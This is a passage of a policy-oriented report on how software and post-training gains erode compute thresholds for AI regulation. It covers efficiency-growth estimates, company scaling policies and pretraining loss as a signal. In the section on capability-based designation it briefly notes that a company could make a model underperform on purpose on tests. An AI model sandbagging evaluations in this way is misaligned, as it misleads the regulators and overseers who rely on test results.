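The researchers then tested whether the savings depended on scale. They trained modern Transformers, Transformers with four older components, and LSTMs at a range of sizes, all below 30 million weights. The modern components saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, but switching from LSTMs to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 for an easy loss target and 29 for a harder one. These figures slightly revise the earlier ones that Epoch AI quoted.

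A little algebra explains the difference. Suppose that the loss, after subtracting a minimum that no model can go below, falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, where C is training compute. Then the factor of compute that the new method saves is

saving ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

where C is what the old method would have used. If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. If a is two-thirds of b, the exponent is one-third, and a thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving ten times larger.

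Gundlach and colleagues used their measurements to estimate the total compute savings since the LSTM at the scale of notable 2023 models, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Their estimate was 3,360-fold. The early Transformer accounted for a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data, accounted for another 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which both become more valuable as compute grows, made up 88 percent of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

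If this is right, part of the apparently steady progress in software comes from old inventions helping more as companies use more compute, and that part would stop growing if compute stayed fixed. The measured rate of progress would also depend on which models are used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design, called mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

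The study's weakest part is the extrapolation. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the largest estimates extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The scaling pattern could easily change over that range. The experiments also leave out data improvements, reinforcement learning and anything invented after 2023.

An old method may also lose a comparison only because nobody found the right settings for it. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple optimizer, was much worse than the standard one for training Transformers, but later work found that the gap was very small with suitable settings. The speedrun has the opposite bias, because a new idea has to beat components that contributors have tuned by hand for months.

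### Further training of the same base model

None of these experiments covers post-training. The best-known comparison that does, between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, dates from 2024. Besides the 29-point rise on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI reports a rise from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

Such big improvements from so little extra training make a large software gain very likely, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI had not published how much compute o1 needed or confirmed that it started from GPT-4o, so Epoch AI had to guess both. o1 also uses more inference compute to reason before it answers, so its scores combine the effects of that compute and the further training.

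SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*, an industry analysis, supports the guess about the starting point. It reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. But OpenAI was increasing the compute for reinforcement learning throughout. If the analysis is correct, the comparison holds pretraining constant but not total compute.

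DeepSeek provided cleaner evidence with R1-Zero, because it measured the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 10 percent to 71 percent after 8,000 training steps. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, and using that compute for more ordinary pretraining would have raised the score very little by comparison. The result covers only mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, so it does not establish an equally large gain on other work.

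Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although both took about the same amount of compute to train. This comparison is broader but less controlled, because the two models are five years apart and differ in almost every respect. It shows the combined effect of all the improvements, including data and post-training, but not how much each contributed.

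The later *RSI-Master* (2026) compares post-training methods more strictly. Several AI agents each try to improve the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using one H100 for 12 hours. Because the base model and the chip are fixed, a better result should come from a better choice of data or training method. However, the agents may also call other AI models, which run on someone else's chips, at up to two million tokens (pieces of text) per minute, or about 1.4 billion tokens over the 12 hours. The one-H100 limit doesn't cover that compute.

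### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare a ten-point rise on a mathematics test with a ten-point rise on a test of web research. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, solved this by converting each improvement into training compute. Their *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. The calculation has four steps:

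1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its score, p.
2. Add the technique to a model trained with the same compute, and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer's developers trained a language model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, which took only about 0.1 percent as much compute as the original training. The model then outperformed the much larger GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Because Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than just matching it, the compute-equivalent gain (C′/C) must be more than 20.

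On question answering, Toolformer beat only a model called OPT, which had used about seven times as much compute. That establishes a gain of at least seven. The result depends on the task, as it does for most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
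| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an early agent scaffold | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT, trained on human feedback | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

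The figure of 3,900 mainly reflects that more pretraining is a very inefficient way to teach a model to follow instructions, not that human feedback made the model thousands of times better. Davidson and colleagues took all their numbers from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single one. They also could not say how the gains combine or whether they hold for larger models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute, at a substantially higher cost per answer.

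The extra compute LATS uses matters if the hardware is fixed, because a company that used LATS for every question could answer only about one-eightieth as many. That would be a serious obstacle for a product with millions of users. But somebody who wants a single dangerous answer can easily get enough compute for it, so a regulator should care about what a model can do with a large compute budget even if few customers ever pay for one.

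### More thinking time and better scaffolding

With more inference compute, a model can write a longer chain of reasoning or produce many separate answers and choose between them. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) set out to explain why accuracy is often found to rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. For example, if doubling the compute from one unit to two adds four percentage points, doubling it from 32 to 64 adds another four. Each further gain takes more compute, and the line has to flatten before 100 percent.

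Because of this pattern, testers can mistake the effect of extra compute for an improvement in the model. In the same example, if a newer model were identical to the old one but the tester gave it eight times as much compute, the tester would record a rise of 12 points. Testers can avoid this mistake by giving both models the same compute budget and repeating the comparison at several budgets.

Experiments from 2026 extend the budgets from minutes to days. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a follow-up to the company's earlier work, with 153 runs of the optimizer speedrun using 18 models and eight Nvidia H200 chips per run. Extra time helped a great deal, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. Claude Fable 5 had cut the training to 3,010 steps after 24 hours and to 2,726 after 8.7 days. Claude Opus 5 went from 3,045 steps to 2,920 in just under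 three days. But a longer run gave the agent more chip time for experiments as well as more time to think, so the gain cannot be credited to inference alone.

Scaffolding had a much smaller effect in this case. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with the Prime Agent scaffold and 2,974 with Kimi Code. These are the best results from several attempts, and a difference of 1.5 percent could be luck. Scaffolding can still change how a model works. *Prime Agent* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run with Prime Agent as with Claude Code. The gain from a scaffold also depends on the task, since web access helps a model that needs current information more than one solving a self-contained puzzle.

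### Applying the results to a secret training run

Software alone can almost certainly produce large gains. The speedrun is particularly convincing evidence because anyone with eight suitable chips can check it by running the old and new code. The size of a company's gain in a secret frontier run is much harder for outsiders to determine, because they have neither the company's old recipe nor its new one, and could not afford to train a frontier model with each even if they had both.

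The company itself would rarely spend large sums training a model with an outdated method. It would more likely compare the two methods at a small scale and extrapolate. Suppose the new method needs half as much compute as the old one at 10^22 FLOP. If the saving doesn't depend on scale, it is still twofold at 10^25 FLOP. If it grows with the cube root of compute, as in the earlier example, it is twentyfold. A single small experiment cannot distinguish between these cases.

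Public experiments are also a poor guide to when a jump has occurred. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by 20 percent in three months. Reasoning training was advancing rapidly that year, but it could not affect the record because the contest ends when pretraining reaches a target loss. And a company that discovers a better pretraining method does not have to enter it in a public contest.

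An auditor with access to the company could ask it to run an older recipe and the current one at several sizes, with the same data and on the same chips. Repeating the test with the older data would show how much of the gain came from better data. The auditor would still have to extrapolate the results to the full-sized run, but could see whether the compute saving was growing with scale.

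## Estimating efficiency growth and adjusting thresholds for it

Outsiders cannot rerun a company's training recipes, but they can compare models that developers have already trained. If a 2025 model matches a 2023 model that used ten times as much compute, better methods or better data must account for the difference. Researchers fit trends to large collections of models to estimate g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows in a year. A regulator could then lower a compute threshold at the same rate, so that it keeps covering models of the same capability.

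### Fitting a trend to many models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's date, size, amount of training data and loss on standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law with no dates in it:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data and L₀ is the lowest possible loss. The other letters are constants. To allow for progress, the researchers multiplied N by e^(nt) and D by e^(dt), where t is the number of years since a reference date. In effect, each weight and each word of training text counts for more over time. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (n + d) years.

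The paper estimated that efficiency doubled about every eight months, which makes g, the growth factor per year, a little under 3. The first version gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The later published version gave a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, which puts g between about 1.5 and 64. The estimate is also out of date, since it stops at 2023, and it covers only pretraining.

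For their sixfold estimate in 2025, Ho and colleagues replaced loss with a capability index:

capability = k × ln C + b

C is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they needed families of models that shared a recipe and differed only in compute. They had enough data for three, all of them generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models that developers had not distilled from others, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

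g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weakest part of the estimate is k. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a g of about 4, while using Llama 3.1 gives about 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The estimate for the whole industry therefore depends heavily on twelve models from one company.

A simpler method is to fit trend lines to the training compute needed to reach fixed levels of capability. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Aaron Scher did this for a series of scores on a capability index. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. A weighted average of the slopes gave a 57-fold fall in required compute per year, and the median gave 16-fold.

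The individual slopes ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, because some lines were based on only a handful of models released within a few months. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would grow 5^12-fold, or 244 million-fold, in a year.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that Scher's result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the method was unreliable because the slopes were so scattered. The commenter still expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold over the following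 year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central value of g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57; overall guess 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's survey | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

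The last row is a personal judgement by Anson Ho, who led the first two studies in the table and says his number might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious range of 2 to 6, taken from a 2024 study.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher's figure is for catch-up, or how quickly developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. These developers can distill the leading model and know that the goal is possible. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because doing so requires guessing how an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, but relies mainly on the fall in compute needed to *run* a model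 at a given level of performance.

A regulator who wants to cover every model above a certain capability needs the catch-up rate, while someone trying to explain a new record at the frontier needs the other rate. Confusing the two could easily make a threshold several times too high or too low.

Better data also accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. Cleaner data, synthetic data and distillation could explain much of it, especially since the usual count of training compute leaves out the teacher model's compute.

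Scale may explain some of the rest. In their 2025 formula, Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ablation experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this is wrong. If so, researchers can mistake the growing benefit of an old invention for a stream of new ones, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites estimates that pretraining efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If those estimates are right, a regulator who lowers a threshold at the frontier rate will lower it too fast once it reaches the range of smaller models.

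Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on the choice of benchmark. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, found that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold depending on whether researchers picked an easy or a difficult target. Early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach a difficult target, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from better algorithms. Developers may also train newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

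Leading companies also rarely disclose how much compute they use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists training compute for models since 2024 among the figures that researchers most need from developers. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that outsiders may have overestimated the compute behind recent Claude models, in which case they have underestimated how efficient those models are.

Even with perfect records, estimates of g could be biased, because Ho and colleagues' 2024 method treats all developers in a given year as equally efficient. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can distort the estimate. If the companies with the best methods also use the most compute, the analysis attributes gains from those methods to compute and underestimates g. It overestimates g if companies with better methods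 use less compute. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating and concedes that the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the whole period studied. An industry average may therefore be badly wrong for any one company.

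Efficiency has very likely been growing by several times a year, since quite different methods and case studies all support this. But the evidence isn't good enough to tell whether it grows by a factor of 3 or 10 a year, and a regulator would have to choose between them.

### A threshold that falls every year

If T0 is today's threshold and t is the number of years from now, the adjusted threshold is

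T(t) = T0 / g^t

Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives these values:

| g | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

An error in g makes the threshold more inaccurate every year. If legislators assume g is 3 and the true value is 6, the threshold will be twice as high as it should be after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. Barnett cites a published range of 3 to 60 for g, which means the correct threshold after two years could be anywhere from 2.8 × 10^22 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a 400-fold difference. Eight H100 chips running at full speed could complete a training run at the lower threshold in about 40 days.

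Lowering the threshold also extends it to smaller developers. A company with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about a month to reach 2.8 × 10^24, which many start-ups and some universities could do. Even if a threshold is unchanged, more models will exceed it over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028.

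Heim and Koessler see efficiency gains as a reason to lower the threshold, because smaller runs become more dangerous, but also as a reason to raise it, because more developers, including poorer ones, can train models that cross it. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency growth as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. A model that was alarming two years ago might not need the same scrutiny now, because society may learn to cope with its capabilities or defenders may gain more from them than attackers.

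They also suggest initially setting the threshold up to about ten times lower, to allow for later improvements in post-training. This margin would help, but if all efficiency gains counted against it, it would last about 15 months with efficiency growing sixfold a year (g = 6) and just over two years with threefold growth (g = 3).

The formula handles sudden gains worst, because g is an average. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading companies often find improvements that multiply efficiency by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. Ten improvements of 1.2 multiply to a little over 6, so a company that finds one every five weeks has about the same g for the year as a company that makes a single sixfold discovery.

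If the sixfold discovery comes at the end of January, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP on 1 January now needs 1.7 × 10^25. The threshold has fallen only to 8.6 × 10^25, so the company can train the model with a fifth of the compute at which the rules apply. If the discovery comes in December instead, the threshold is too low for most of the year, and the regulator examines models that are less capable than it intended.

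Statisticians would detect a jump in software efficiency late, because they need several later models with known dates, scores and compute before the trend changes noticeably. By then the new method may be in general use. This delay matters because past progress has been uneven. Epoch AI credits the Transformer alone with almost two years of average progress, and Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design.

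### What happened when developers tried it

The leading companies' safety policies once tied new safety tests to growth in effective compute, a measure that accounts for both bigger training runs and better methods. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's framework of December 2023 required them after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind aimed, in its framework of May 2024, to test after every sixfold increase.

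Unlike the thresholds in law, these rules could be triggered by a software gain alone. If a company kept its training runs the same size and g was 6, it would have to test again after about nine months under Anthropic's rule, five months under OpenAI's and a year under Google DeepMind's. If training compute also grew fivefold a year, those intervals would shrink to about five, two and a half, and six months.

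A company can't calculate effective compute from its hardware alone, so it has to measure how well the new model performs and estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. Heim and Koessler note that there is no agreed measure of performance, or agreed stage of development at which to measure it. Pretraining loss is smooth and convenient to use, but it doesn't reflect improvements from post-training. Using capability tests means doing much of the testing before the company knows whether testing is due.

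All three companies seem to have anticipated this. Anthropic also promised tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools, and Google DeepMind planned them after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI added "major algorithmic breakthrough" as a separate trigger for testing. This clause was probably the most useful for detecting a sudden software gain, though OpenAI decided what counted as major.

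The companies later moved away from fixed multiples. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but let six months' worth of post-training improvements accumulate before requiring a new assessment. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind called for regular tests of its most powerful models and of any that might show an exceptional increase in capability. OpenAI's April 2025 revision covered any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching one of its capability thresholds.

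In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that the policy's third version, from 2026, relies on periodic risk reports, a safety roadmap and approval by senior figures for big advances in capability. He thinks its central principle is trust, because Anthropic can change the contents whenever it likes.

Reasoning models are probably a large part of the explanation. Setting a threshold as a multiple of effective compute made sense while companies improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs and could predict the results from scaling laws, but much less once a modest amount of further training could greatly raise a model's scores in mathematics.

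The newer rules are tied more closely to what a model can do, which is what matters, but they are harder to enforce. An auditor with access to Anthropic's scaling curves could have checked whether the company had passed a fourfold increase in effective compute without running the tests, whereas "plausible" and "exceptional" leave the company plenty of room for interpretation. Heim and Koessler thought effective compute was best suited to use inside companies and advised regulators not to adopt it. The companies' experience supports the advice to regulators but casts some doubt on how well the measure works inside companies.

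### Alternatives to a moving number

Lawmakers could set the threshold at the compute used in the largest training run so far, or at a tenth of it. Nobody would have to estimate g, the rate of efficiency growth, and the rule would always cover a fairly small group of leading models. But the threshold would rise as training runs grew, when it should fall as efficiency improves.

Suppose the largest run today uses 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. After two more years at that rate, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If g is 6, a developer could by then match today's best model with 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 90 times below the threshold. A relative threshold is therefore reasonable for studying new capabilities when they first appear, but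 a poor choice for keeping track of a particular dangerous one.

The EU's AI Act mixes the two approaches. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a standard that rises as models improve. The 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed until the European Commission changes it, and the Act requires the Commission to do so when necessary in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware may be a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^25 FLOP, but they don't make a model trained with that much compute any more capable.

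**Weights for different kinds of compute.** A regulator could count each operation of post-training more heavily than an operation of pretraining. Heim and Koessler's figures for post-training (a 5- to 20-fold gain for 1 percent of the compute) imply that each operation would have to count as 400 to 1,900 pretraining operations. The right weight also depends on the method and the task, and developers would have a strong incentive to classify their work under the category with the lowest weight.

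Separate limits for different kinds of compute would be simpler, because nobody would have to convert one kind into another. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. But some entire frontier models may now take less compute than that to train, so such a limit would miss most improvements from post-training.

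**Designation by capability.** The regulator could ignore compute and put a model under stricter rules based on how it performs in tests. This is the only alternative here that responds to a software gain of any kind, whether it comes from training, longer thinking or better tools. Heim and Koessler preferred compute as the first filter because capability tests have several drawbacks. Nobody can run them before training begins, small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results, and failing to find a capability doesn't prove that it is absent. A company can also choose favourable tests or make a model underperform on purpose.

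They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Some frontier models are now trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the choice of which models evaluators examine has to depend on something other than a model's own training compute.

The best trigger may be how much money or compute a company spends on making AI more capable. SB 53 already selects companies partly by their revenue. Regulators could then examine all of a selected company's models. This trigger would not depend on g, and a company would keep its duties even if a breakthrough made training ten times cheaper.

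The necessary records could exist fairly soon. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose and chip-hours of every job on their chips and publish the share of chip-hours used for capabilities research. They want to verify a slowdown, and in their example the share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. A regulator could use the same records to decide which companies to cover. They warn that their basic scheme would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but they think the error could stay around 6 percent with stricter auditing. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of its compute allocation.

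Research spending would be a poor signal of a capability jump, since a company can double its budget and discover nothing, or make a major discovery with a small experiment. It is more useful for choosing which companies to monitor. This works best if large companies can keep their methods secret for a while, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is proprietary. But if smaller companies catch up anywhere near as fast as Scher estimates, one of them could reach the same capability within a year or two with a hundredth of the compute and a research budget far too small to trigger the rule.

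## Pretraining loss as a signal

Outsiders who estimate efficiency growth have to wait for a developer to release a model, and then usually guess how much compute went into it. The developer gets an earlier signal from pretraining loss, which it can measure as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and often months before release. Leading companies rarely share these figures, but OpenAI published its own on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed twelve days later.

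### How to calculate it

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate its log-perplexity, researchers show it text from outside its training data and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. Raschka notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that this is the same quantity as cross-entropy loss.

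Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15. Half of the total comes from the last token, which had the lowest probability. The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

Loss can fall without extra training compute because it depends on effective compute (E = C × A), where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If the part of the loss above its lowest possible value is proportional to E^(−0.15), doubling E removes about a tenth of that part. The drop is the same whether the developer doubles its training compute or finds a method that is twice as efficient, so the loss alone doesn't show which happened. Better data can also lower the loss, but a model trained on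 more text that resembles the test text will predict that text better even if it hasn't improved at anything else.

### OpenAI's figures and the break in February 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is at 0.761, and an unreleased model is at 0.732. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37 percent with GPT-3.5 to 47 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

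The test text comes from OpenAI's own code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes about that model, quotes OpenAI staff as saying they know this code is "not out there", so the models can't have learned it from the web. If the test text were too similar to the training data, a change that only helped a model memorise would look like a gain in intelligence.

Pachocki argues that tests of particular skills stop being useful once models do well on them, while loss has stayed informative. He also links levels of loss to new abilities, saying that step-by-step reasoning became productive at about GPT-4's level and that models below 0.8 showed "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. But he drew these connections afterwards. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarks that nobody had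 predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A falling loss is therefore a reason to test a model more thoroughly, but it gives little idea of what the tests will find.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

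The exact ratio deserves little weight because only a few models came out after the break. Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) says METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Even a fourfold change would be large.

Anthropic's figures show something similar but weaker. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists many of them. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, is at 0.237. The company's best unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November, a fall of about 0.04 a year since April.

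The same report shows how much earlier than the public a developer can know about a gain. In August, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, before it released Fable 5.2 with about the same loss. A regulator who received loss figures when pretraining ended could have started to prepare before the release.

### Whether compute or better methods caused the break

OpenAI's loss barely moved for much of the period before 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, the loss barely moved because the company kept using the same base model. The slow trend before the break would then mainly reflect that choice, not the pace of OpenAI's pretraining research.

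In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) uses this to offer a rival explanation of the break and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a new model called Spud, from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research arriving at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing capacity that it could not exploit before. gw argues that other explanations have to beat this one, but doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

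It would be a mistake, though, to treat this account as ruling out a software gain.

It combines better methods with more compute, and the methods count as software even if researchers discovered them slowly. But a backlog does change the forecast, because it produces a one-off jump, after which the loss should fall more slowly again. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, and if gw is right, that may be a better guide to the future than 0.156.

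To tell whether the drop in loss came from more compute or better methods, outsiders would mainly need to know how much compute was used to train each model. Raschka asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the x-axis instead of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the earlier models' curve, more compute would explain the drop. If they lay well below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or data. Small controlled training runs of the old and new recipes would be a further check.

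Without such data, outsiders can't even convert the drop in loss into effective compute, because the lowest possible loss is unknown. Under the same assumption as before, that the loss above the minimum shrinks in proportion to E^(−0.15), the drop from GPT-4.5, at 0.876, to GPT-6.2 Astra implies that effective compute grew about 11-fold if the minimum is 0.5 and about 114-fold if it is 0.65.

### Reinforcement learning barely changes the loss

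Kaplan replied to Pachocki with a comparison of loss and capability. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 both score higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Epoch AI's public index gives very similar scores, about 143 for o1 and 147 for o3, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's version.

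Anthropic's models behave the same way. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the index rises by 4.7 points while the loss falls by only 0.002.

These comparisons are strong evidence that capability can change even when pretraining loss is steady. Reinforcement learning, better tools and longer thinking can all raise capability after the loss is measured. Pachocki lists progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal.

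How much a loss figure misses in general is harder to say, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an estimate for open models. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) would have continued with no improvement in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models, or would hold if a limit on loss pushed companies to put all their effort into post-training.

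Loss can also improve abruptly without a matching jump in measured capability. OpenAI's loss has a sharp break in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index shows one at that time, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss should not be read as a sevenfold acceleration in capability. Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note of December 5, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes. METR's hypothesis is that OpenAI's progress came mostly from this skill in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, while the overall pace changed much less than the contribution of either one.

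### Tokenizers

Companies split text into tokens differently, which can distort comparisons of average loss per token. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to a shared limit than equally good models from OpenAI.

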